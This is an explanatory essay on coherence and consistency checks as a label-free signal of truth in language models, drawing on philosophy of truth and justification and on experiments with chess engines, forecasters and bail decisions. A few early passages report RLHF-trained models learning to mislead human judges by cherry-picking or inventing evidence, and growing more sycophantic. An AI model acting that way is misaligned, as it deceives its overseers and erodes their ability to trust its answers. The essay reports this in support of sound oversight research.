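# Coherence as an unsupervised signal of truth in language models

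## What does it mean to use coherence as a test of truth?

The straightforward way to find out whether a language model's answer is right is to compare it with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as someone knows it independently of the model. Quite often nobody knows the correct answer. Coherence is one proposed substitute, which involves checking whether the model's answers fit together under stated rules of logic, probability or mutual support. For example, a model that answers yes to both "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 81?" has made a mistake somewhere, and one can see this without doing the sum.

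A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, such as the word "true" next to a worked solution to an arithmetic problem. A golden label is one that researchers treat as ground truth. In supervised learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) until its outputs match the labels. Unsupervised learning uses examples without labels. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually rely on human supervision, either demonstrations of good answers or ratings of the model's own answers.

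### Why look for a signal without labels?

Both kinds of human supervision can teach a model the wrong thing. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that learns to imitate human writing will also imitate human errors, including common misconceptions. The paper attributes this problem to the training objective rather than the model's ability, so a larger model probably would not fix it.

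Ratings have a different weakness: raters reward what looks right to them. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the first model to score well with the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between looking right and being right. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards modelled on human judgement. They hired people to judge the outputs before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, the judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task (depending on the reward) and by 14.3 on programming, but correctness barely changed.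 On one version of the reading task, the judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent but untrue arguments. Because a model can learn to make false arguments consistent, a coherence test has reason to look for agreement across many separate answers and not just within one argument.

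Other work finds the same tradeoff. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF pushed the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common on a benchmark of marketplace scenarios. RLHF can also increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training on a learned reward does this when, among the answers the starting model would have given, the reward is higher on average for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it. The reward picks up this bias from raters who prefer agreement, and training amplifies it.

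Even impartial raters find some questions too hard to judge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time. A base model reached 80% with ground-truth labels, and also with labels that the researchers obtained from the model itself. Expert answer keys can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The graders had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but a closer look showed that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

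Mathematics shows what a better situation looks like. AI agents have solved important open problems there, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among them, and mathematicians need not take such results on trust, because a proof in a formal language such as Lean can go through a proof checker. The checker's core, its kernel, examines the proof step by step and applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote it. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) relies on this for a release of 1,945,081 lines, which nobody could sensibly read through. The guarantee has limits. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses, the kernel checks the proof and not the statement, so a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the intended one. Kernels also have bugs. In July 2026 one of them let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz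 conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, according to the developers' account that skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes. The developers fixed it an hour after someone reported that the same bug yielded a proof of a plain falsehood. (So even here a contradiction did the exposing.)

However, a proof checker is an outside test, and its result does not depend on the model's opinions. Most questions have no such test. No program can certify a diagnosis, a bail decision or a forecast for 2028, and all we can check may be whether the answers fit together. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe two ways to proceed without good labels for the task. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy questions, which people can label well, in the hope that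 what it learns carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model to give the answers it is capable of without any external labels, so it needs some other signal, and coherence is the main candidate.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who connects coherence with truth may be making any of three claims.

- *The identity claim.* Truth consists in coherence: what makes a belief true is that it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. This is a position in philosophy, the coherence theory of truth.
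- *The evidence claim.* Truth is something else, presumably a match with how things are, but answers that fit together are more likely to be true than answers that clash.
- *The training claim.* If one changes a model so that its answers fit together better, they will also become more accurate.

The methods in this field need only the evidence claim and the training claim, and their experiments presuppose that the identity claim is false, or at least irrelevant. Burns and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both score their coherent answers against golden labels and report how many are wrong. Doing so would make little sense if passing the coherence test were enough to make an answer right.

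A contradiction proves that there is an error, but consistency doesn't prove that a set of answers is true, and philosophers disagree about how much it should raise our confidence in them. The claim that training a model to be coherent makes it more truthful needs further support. A consistent witness is, other things equal, more believable than an inconsistent one, but coaching a witness to be consistent doesn't make the testimony any truer. Similarly, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, but that adjusting a forecaster's predictions to remove inconsistencies did not improve its accuracy. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) argues in favour of training for consistency, but concedes that a model can avoid contradiction by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. It recommends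 combining such training with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers.

### The rules

A consistency constraint is a rule about how answers to different questions must be related. In the general form that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, if questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers are not related in that way, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which.

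Many of the rules apply to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. In the table below, cr(A) is the credence in claim A. Several of the examples come from Fluri and colleagues and from Paleka and colleagues.

| Constraint | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | cr(A) + cr(not A) = 1 | A forecaster breaks the rule with 0.5 for "this candidate will win" and 0.7 for "someone else will win". |
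| Exclusive answers | cr(A) + cr(B) ≤ 1 if A and B cannot both be true | The Democrats and the Republicans cannot each have a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. |
| Entailment | cr(A) ≤ cr(B) if A implies B | If Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of surviving the group stage is at least 50%. |
| Conjunction | max(0, cr(A) + cr(B) − 1) ≤ cr(A and B) ≤ min(cr(A), cr(B)) | With credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B, the credence in "both" must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. |
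| Invariance under rewording | The same question gets the same answer | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" |
| Mutual predictability | Each label in a set is likely, given all the others | If nineteen worked sums carry labels that match their arithmetic, the matching label should be the likely one for the twentieth. |

Invariance covers more than paraphrase, and Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of it, because the model changes its answer to the same question when the user hints at which answer they would like. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the fault is visible only when we compare the two.

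Mutual predictability is the odd one out. The other rules follow from logic, from probability or from the meaning of the question, and they hold for any model whatever. Mutual predictability is relative to a particular model, because the model does the predicting. Wen and colleagues compute it for a set of examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on. For each example they show the model the other examples with their labels, which makes a few-shot prompt (a prompt that contains some labelled examples before the question), and read off the probability that the model gives to the label in place. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

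score = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

A high score means that the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model can pick up from the examples, such as "the arithmetic is correct", though this may not be the idea the researcher had in mind. Labeling every example "true" also gives a high score, because each label is then very easy to predict from the rest. To avoid this uninformative, or degenerate, solution, Wen and colleagues add a logical rule, for instance that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true.

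### How much a rule can settle

A very small case shows what such a rule does. Two worked solutions to the same arithmetic problem end in different numbers, 40 and 50. Claim A is that the answer is 40, and claim B is that the answer is 50. Each claim is either true or false, which makes four possible assignments:

| Claim A | Claim B | Allowed under "not both true"? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | no |
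| true | false | yes |
| false | true | yes |
| false | false | yes |

The rule removes one assignment and gives no reason to prefer any of the three that remain. The last row has to stay because both solutions may be wrong. As worded, the rule therefore excludes the trivial labelling in which every answer is true, but not the equally trivial one in which every answer is false. If B were the negation of A, only the two middle rows would survive, and swapping true and false turns one into the other.

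With more questions, more wrong assignments pass the coherence test. Ten unrelated yes-no questions, each written out once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, give twenty claims and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to label them true or false. The negation rule, which requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, cuts these to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Only one of these labels every claim correctly, and another that labels every claim incorrectly is just as coherent. Adding compound claims doesn't reduce the 1,024, because each assignment determines a label for every "A and B" that keeps the enlarged set coherent. If claims are given credences instead of labels, assigning 0.5 to all of them also satisfies the negation rule but doesn't indicate which answers are right.

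Conjunction does help in one situation, when a method has already sorted claims into two piles, true and false, but we don't know which pile is which. Burns and colleagues suggest taking one claim from each pile and joining them with "and". Since one of the two is false, the joint claim is false, so whichever pile the method puts it in must be the false pile. With this test we can tell which pile is which, but we can't show that the method sorted the claims by truth in the first place.

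So logic alone leaves far too many candidates, and all of these methods rely on the model to narrow them down. The assumption, as Burns and colleagues put it, is that truth has a structure that few other features inside a language model are likely to share, so a coherent pattern found there will tend to be the true one. Whether this holds depends on what other coherent patterns the model contains. For instance, an accurate representation of what people believe might pass many of the same tests.

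Researchers look for coherence in a model's outputs, in its activations, or in a set of labels for a whole dataset. The simplest approach is to compare the model's answers to related questions, as Fluri and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues do, which requires only the ability to query the model. Burns and colleagues use the activations, the numbers inside the model that represent a text while the model processes it. They feed in contrast pairs, each of which is the same question written out twice, once with each of two opposite answers. They then fit a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and leaves the model unchanged, so that its verdicts on the two versions are opposite and confident. This requires access to the model's internals, but the activations may carry information about the right answer even when the model's reply is wrong. Wen and colleagues search for a set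 of labels that scores well on mutual predictability and breaks no logical rule, then train the model on those labels.

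## Why should coherent answers be more likely to be true?

Logic alone allows many coherent assignments of truth values, so the claim that coherence is evidence of truth needs other support. Philosophers have looked for that support for over a century. One school avoided the problem by holding that truth consists in coherence, which would make any coherent set of answers true.

### Truth as coherence

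The main rival to the coherence theory of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, is the correspondence theory, on which an objective feature of the world makes a proposition true. Metaphysics led the British idealists to coherence around 1900. They thought of reality as something like a collection of beliefs, and in that case there is nothing outside beliefs for a belief to match. (The philosophers Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that the label probably came from the idealists' critic Bertrand Russell, and that the idealists never quite held the theory that now bears it.)

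Neurath (1932) reached a similar view in *Protocol Sentences* by thinking about science. A protocol sentence is an observation report that names its observer, such as "Otto saw a table at 3:15". Rudolf Carnap, a fellow member of the Vienna Circle, held that such reports need no verification. Neurath replied with an imaginary scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once, noting with the left that the room contains only a table and with the right that it contains only a bird. The two notes can't both be kept, though we may be unable to tell which to discard. So scientists compare each new sentence with those they already accept. If it clashes, they either discard it or revise the others until everything fits, in which case they call it true. Consistency checks on language models are like the sorting machine Neurath pictured, which rings a bell when it finds a contradiction, and then somebody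 has to replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.

Brand Blanshard, an American idealist, argued in 1939 that truth cannot be correspondence with objective facts, because coherence is the test of truth. If truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match the facts, and coherence would not be a test of truth. According to the encyclopedia, Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A smoke alarm is a good test for fire, even though fire does not consist in the ringing of alarms. The evidence claim treats coherence as this kind of test for truth.

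Russell (1907) made the best-known objection to the coherence theory of truth in a paper against the idealist Harold Joachim, part of which he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). His example was the proposition "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford who died in 1901, was not hanged. A coherence theorist will answer that the proposition clashes with known facts, but Russell replied that those facts must then already be true in some ordinary sense that the theory has not explained. One could build a whole system of false propositions that includes the hanging, "as in a good novel", and coherence alone would not make that system worse than the real one. Joachim had appealed to experience to single out one system. Russell pointed out that imagining the hanging is also an experience, so Joachim needs the kind of experience in which we learn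 that something is true, and this again takes truth for granted.

Coherence theorists answer that a true proposition must cohere with a set of propositions that people believe, not just any made-up set, and nobody believes the propositions that would cohere with the hanging. Ralph Walker objected in 1989 that it is then a plain fact which set people believe, and that this fact does not consist in coherence. Defenders reply that they can accept such a fact without making it the truth condition of any proposition, and the encyclopedia leaves some doubt about whether Walker's objection succeeds. A further difficulty is that no one's beliefs settle some truths, such as how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807.

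Moritz Schlick, also of the Vienna Circle, made a criticism in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that is more useful to someone with many unverified answers. He remarked that on Neurath's view a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a chemistry textbook. One can make a contradictory set of statements consistent in several ways, by dropping different members, and the results will be incompatible with one another. He thought coherence had seemed sufficient only because its defenders had in mind statements that actually occur in science, which originate in observation. How far we trust a statement depends on where it came from. A novelist's sentences agree because the novelist made them agree, but if reports agree and nobody arranged it, the agreement needs an explanation, and one possible explanation is that the reports are true.

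### Coherence as a reason to believe

Most philosophers who now call themselves coherentists use coherence to explain justification, or when a person has good reason to believe something, and accept a correspondence theory of truth. They start from a regress of reasons. If Lucy knows that she will pass an exam, she has reasons, such as how well she prepared. Those reasons need further reasons, and so on without end. To solve this problem, Laurence BonJour proposed in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief. A system is justified if it is coherent enough, and a particular belief is justified by belonging to such a system. For BonJour, the beliefs in a coherent system must be logically consistent and should have many strong inferential links between them. A system is less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies.

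Other definitions are simpler. In 1934, the British philosopher A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from all the others together. Few sets of everyday beliefs meet that condition, and in 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis relaxed it to require only that each belief be more probable if the others are true. Consider three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns the type of gun that the robber used, and John deposited a large sum the next day. None follows from the other two, but each is more likely if the other two are true. The mutual predictability score of Wen and colleagues has nearly the same form, with a single language model supplying all the probabilities.

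The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections to any theory that bases justification on coherence. The isolation objection is that coherence depends on relations within a system of beliefs, and it is unclear why these should reveal anything about the world outside. The alternative systems objection, which resembles Russell's, is that for any coherent system there are equally coherent systems that contradict it. If coherence alone justified beliefs, the beliefs in all these systems would be justified for whoever held them.

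The usual reply gives some beliefs a special standing because they are close to experience. Lewis called them "supposed facts asserted", and BonJour wrote of "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which occur to a person without inference. Donald Davidson (1983) instead held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, but that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, since the events around people cause their beliefs and nobody could interpret a speaker who was wrong about nearly everything. Every belief therefore has a presumption in its favour, which coherence with the rest strengthens. *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* (Brons, 2016) takes this to be a theory of justification, despite appearances. Davidson's view would need further argument to cover language models, which have learned mostly from text about the world.

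### Lewis's witnesses

Lewis used the example of witnesses to explain how coherence could support belief. Suppose several people, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but their agreement would be very unlikely unless they were telling the truth, since a false witness could tell many different stories.

Some numbers make this precise. One of 100 suspects committed a crime, and at the start each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the culprit half the time, and when wrong is equally likely to name any of the other 99. The chance that a wrong witness lands on one particular innocent person is therefore small, and the overall chance of that mistake is 0.5/99, or 1 in 198. Suppose a witness names Smith. Bayes's theorem gives the effect of the report on the odds:

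odds after = odds before × P(report | Smith guilty) / P(report | Smith innocent)

The ratio on the right is (1/2)/(1/198) = 99. The odds on Smith's guilt were 1 to 99, so the report makes them even, which is a probability of 0.5. A second, independent witness who also names Smith multiplies the odds by 99 again, making them 99 to 1.

| What happened | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken | 0.01 |
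| One witness names Smith | 0.50 |
| Two independent witnesses name Smith | 0.99 |
| One witness names Smith and another copies | 0.50 |
| Two witnesses pick a name at random, and both pick Smith | 0.01 |

A copied report would match the original whether or not Smith did it, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the probability that he did. The same is true of random guesses, since a guesser names Smith one time in a hundred whoever the culprit is. Two guesses that happen to agree are therefore perfectly coherent but provide no evidence about who did it.

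The argument therefore needs two conditions. The witnesses must be independent, meaning that, given whether the story is true, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. They must also have some initial reliability, meaning that a single report raises the probability of the story. Lewis accepted both conditions. BonJour thought the witness example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", as long as the witnesses were independent. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that some is required. If a report by itself leaves the probability unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports together also leaves the probability unchanged.

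Some philosophers have since defended BonJour's position. William Roche suggested in 2010 that a report "lacks credibility" in BonJour's sense when it leaves the story at probability 0.5, which need not be its probability beforehand. By this definition the witnesses in the table lack credibility, even though each raised Smith's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, so it is no surprise that their agreement helps. Huemer came to doubt his own proof and in 2011 proposed different versions of both conditions. He now counted a report as having no credibility of its own if, when the second witness does not confirm it, the report leaves the probability unchanged. Agreement can add support under these conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they depart from the way people normally apply probability theory.

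Under Lewis's conditions, coherence can amplify existing credibility but cannot create it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that philosophers do not think this is strong enough to count as coherentism. It would be enough for language models, if the conditions hold.

### More coherent, less probable

Researchers who search for the most coherent set of answers also have to assume that a more coherent set is more likely to be true than a less coherent one. That isn't guaranteed, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable.

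Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. In a version that the encyclopedia's entry on justification uses, one source tells us that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit poorly together until a third source reports that Tweety is a penguin. The third claim makes the set more coherent, but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two are. Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that the reports themselves count as evidence, so we should compare the probability of the larger set given all three reports with the probability of the smaller set given two. The larger set's probability can then be higher.

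But Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in 2003, and Olsson, in 2005, proved theorems that are harder to get around. They considered any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable if the witnesses are rather unreliable and the other if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. Olsson obtained a similar result for two witnesses who make the same report.

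A small model shows how such a reversal happens. Two witnesses make the same report. Each is either reliable, and reports a claim exactly when it is true, or a guesser, who reports it with a probability equal to its prior, whether or not it is true. One standard measure of coherence, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so agreement on an improbable claim counts as more coherent. The two reports have a coherence of 10 if the claim's prior probability was 0.1, and of 2 if it was 0.5.

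| Chance that each witness is reliable | Probability of the claim after both reports, prior 0.1 (coherence 10) | The same, prior 0.5 (coherence 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The more coherent pair of reports is more likely to be true when the witnesses are reliable half the time, but if they are mostly guessing, their striking agreement is probably luck.

Olsson's theorem lets the priors vary, which may seem to make the comparison unfair, but Bovens and Hartmann also held the prior probability of the contents fixed and still got their reversal. Several critics want to hold even more fixed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make coherence a guide to truth by definition. Staffan Angere's computer simulations of 2007 and 2008 were more encouraging. For almost all the established measures, most cases of higher coherence were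 also cases of higher probability, so coherence is still a useful rule of thumb. It is harder to rely on with a language model, because the exceptions depend on how reliable the source is, and people use coherence when they can't check that.

### Bets and squared errors

So far coherence has meant mutual support. For credences, it usually means only that they obey the laws of probability, and some arguments linking this kind of coherence to truth don't involve witnesses.

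The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a credence as a price. Someone with credence 0.7 in P regards €0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if P is true. If this person also has credence 0.6 in not-P, they regard €0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if P is false. Buying both tickets costs €1.30, and exactly one will pay, so the buyer loses €0.30 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the credences had added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could have guaranteed this person a loss by buying both tickets from them instead. A person's credences allow a Dutch book exactly when they violate the laws of probability.

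*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses a version that limits the total stakes to one ticket. In the example, the bookmaker sells half a ticket on each claim, takes in €0.65, pays out €0.50 and keeps €0.15. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45, so each number has to move by 0.15. The guaranteed profit always equals this distance, which makes it a measure of incoherence, and researchers have used profits of this kind to score AI forecasters. For a large collection of logically related claims, however, checking that no Dutch book exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people check small groups of claims.

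Losing money is a practical misfortune, and someone who never bets might not mind being incoherent. The philosopher James Joyce therefore gave a different argument in 1998, which concerns accuracy. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and add up the scores. Lower is better. Here are the incoherent credences and the nearest coherent ones:

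| Credence in P, in not-P | Total if P is true | Total if P is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair's squared error is 0.045 lower whether P is true or false, so we can know it is more accurate without knowing which is the case. If we plot each pair of credences in P and not-P as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest point on that line to (0.7, 0.6) is (0.55, 0.45), and the move there is at right angles to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the move reduces the squared distance to both ends by the square of its length, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

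For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible situation. This is called accuracy dominance, and no coherent set is dominated in this way. Predd and colleagues extended the result in 2009 from squared error to a wide family of scoring rules. Dragonevskiy extends the squared-error case to partial repairs, which enforce only some of the constraints.

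The theorem guarantees only that some coherent credences beat a given incoherent pair whether or not P is true, and most coherent credences do not. For credences of 0.7 in P and 0.6 in not-P, only coherent pairs with a credence in P between about 0.53 and 0.57 are sure to have a lower total squared error. Any other coherent pair does better or worse depending on whether P is true. If P is true, for example, the coherent credences 0.05 in P and 0.95 in not-P have a total squared error of 0.9025 + 0.9025 = 1.805, four times the 0.45 of the incoherent pair.

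The gain also applies to the set of claims as a whole, not to each claim. If P is true, the repair makes the credence in P worse (0.55 instead of 0.7) and improves only the credence in not-P, so scoring only the answer to the original question would show a loss. The theorem is therefore compatible with Paleka and colleagues' finding that forecasters did not become more accurate when their predictions were adjusted for consistency. The gain is small, since the repair removes only a tenth of the total error of 0.45. The rest comes from not knowing whether P is true, which making the two credences consistent cannot fix. Dragonevskiy concludes that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

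### How many witnesses is one model?

When a language model gives the same answer to ten different wordings of a question, this looks like ten witnesses agreeing. We can use Lewis's two conditions to check whether the comparison holds.

Initial reliability is the easier condition to meet. A model trained on a great deal of human writing is right about many things, so any one of its answers is normally some evidence of the truth. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define coherence by how briefly one can describe all the answers together. They attribute the success of label-free methods to information already in the pretrained model, so their accuracy guarantee depends on how closely the model approximates the process that generated the correct answers. Like Lewis, they would expect coherence to add nothing where the model knows nothing.

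Independence is much more doubtful, and even a small departure from it matters. In the example with 100 suspects, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the witnesses got their story from a single source, which is itself right half the time, and that otherwise they are independent. When two witnesses name Smith, the probability of guilt is 0.84, down from 0.99. With three it is 0.76, and with ten it is 0.50. The probability falls as more witnesses agree because independent witnesses who are each right half the time would rarely all name the culprit. Ten of them would do so only about once in a thousand cases, so their agreement is a sign that they share a source, in which case they count as one witness.

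Ten answers from one model all come from the same weights, trained on the same text. Repeating the question shows whether the model's answer is stable, so it helps catch random errors, but it can't expose a mistake the model learned from its training text.

Errors can also coincide without any copying. The calculation assumed that wrong witnesses were equally likely to name any of the 99 innocent people. Suppose instead that every wrong witness names Jones, who has a criminal record. Two independent witnesses then both name Jones a quarter of the time, whether or not Jones is guilty. Their agreement is therefore no evidence against Jones, and the probability of guilt stays at 0.01, although each witness is right as often as before. Common misconceptions have the same effect. Most people who are wrong about the capital of Australia say Sydney, so a model trained on their writing has seen that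 answer in many apparently separate sources.

One of Dragonevskiy's theorems concerns training text in which half of the writers assert a claim, the other half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. Suppose 70% of the first group's writing is formal, compared with 30% of the second's. A model that predicts this text perfectly will have a credence of 0.7 in the claim when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. More data would not remove the inconsistency, because the model is correctly predicting which group would be writing. Comparing the model's credences across wordings reveals the disagreement between the groups, but it would not reveal a mistake that both groups made, because the credence would then be the same in either style.

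Agreement between answers is stronger evidence of truth when the answers could have gone wrong independently. If a model adds 22 and 59 to get 81, then checks the result by subtracting 59 from 81, an error in one calculation will probably not produce a matching error in the other. But if the model is asked for Australia's capital in two different wordings, both answers are likely to draw on the same memory, so they can agree even when that memory is wrong.

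## Can logical checks expose errors in a model that knows more than its examiners?

A model may give the same answer ten times only because it has learned a mistake thoroughly. Contradictory answers are stronger evidence of error, because at least one of them must be wrong. Fluri and colleagues turned this into a testing method. The examiner picks a consistency constraint, writes many groups of questions it applies to, asks the model each question separately, and counts the groups whose answers break the constraint. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call it metamorphic testing.

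The examiner has to understand how the questions are related, which is usually much easier than answering them. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can use logical checks on an engine that would beat any grandmaster.

### Turning the chessboard

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far above human level. It scores each position from −1 (the player to move should lose) to 1 (the player to move should win). People know that Leela is strong because it wins games, but they can't tell whether a score of 0.3 for a particular position is right. Fluri and colleagues tested the scores against four rules:

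- *Board transformations.* In a position without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should leave the score unchanged.
- *Recommended moves.* A score already assumes best play, so it should hardly change after the engine's own preferred move.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- *Position mirroring.* If White and Black swap their whole set-ups, the player to move has the same prospects as before.

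They applied the first rule to 200,000 randomly generated positions and each of the others to 400,000 positions from a database of games. The table shows how often two scores that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
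| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), turning the board moved the score by more than a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

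Eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to make the inconsistency larger, and found up to nine times as many severe failures. A failure rate therefore depends partly on how hard the examiner looks for failures, and a low rate from random sampling may be a poor guide to what an adversary could find.

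### Sports records and bail

The same researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models from 2023, on questions about the future. Some questions asked for a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100 metres world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some of the forecasts had the record getting slower, which is impossible. Other questions came in pairs (an event and its negation), in several wordings, or in groups of four whose answers should obey Bayes's rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

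| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on everything except Bayes's rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a hint that complicated checks will go on catching errors as models improve. The Bayes's rule row isn't comparable with the others, though, because its score is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 therefore counts as strong, while the answers to a pair of negated questions have to be off by 0.2. Random variation explains only a little of the result. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, the variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations under rewording.

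To test bail decisions, the researchers used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating a risk-scoring system. They made ten altered copies of each record, some clearly worse and some clearly better, by switching the arrest between a misdemeanour and a felony or changing the number of earlier crimes. GPT-3.5-turbo then decided whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, for instance one with an added felony.

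The rule that a judge should not favour people with longer records comes from law and common sense rather than from a theorem, but few people would dispute it. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the violation rate was low because each suspect was described by only a few facts, which let the model follow a simple policy. A simple policy is easy to apply consistently even if it is bad; for example, a model that refused bail to everybody would pass this check perfectly.

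They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

### What a violation proves

Wrong answers can also pass a consistency check. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's answers will never contradict each other, whatever events we ask about.

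A violation also doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The second event implies the first, so its probability can't be higher. One could raise the first number to 50%, lower the second to 40%, or set both to 45%. The best choice depends on the true probabilities, which we can't work out from the two forecasts alone. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, setting both to 45% improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and changing it to 45% makes it wrong.

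A violation proves an error only if the examiner has written the questions correctly. If two "paraphrases" differ slightly in meaning, different answers could both be right. This matters more now that language models write most of the test questions. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write theirs and another model screen them, then read 150 of the approved groups themselves. They found no bad ones, but the true rate of bad groups could still be as high as about 2%. If a forecaster appears to break the rules in only one group in a thousand, most of those violations could come from faulty questions.

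### Putting a price on a contradiction
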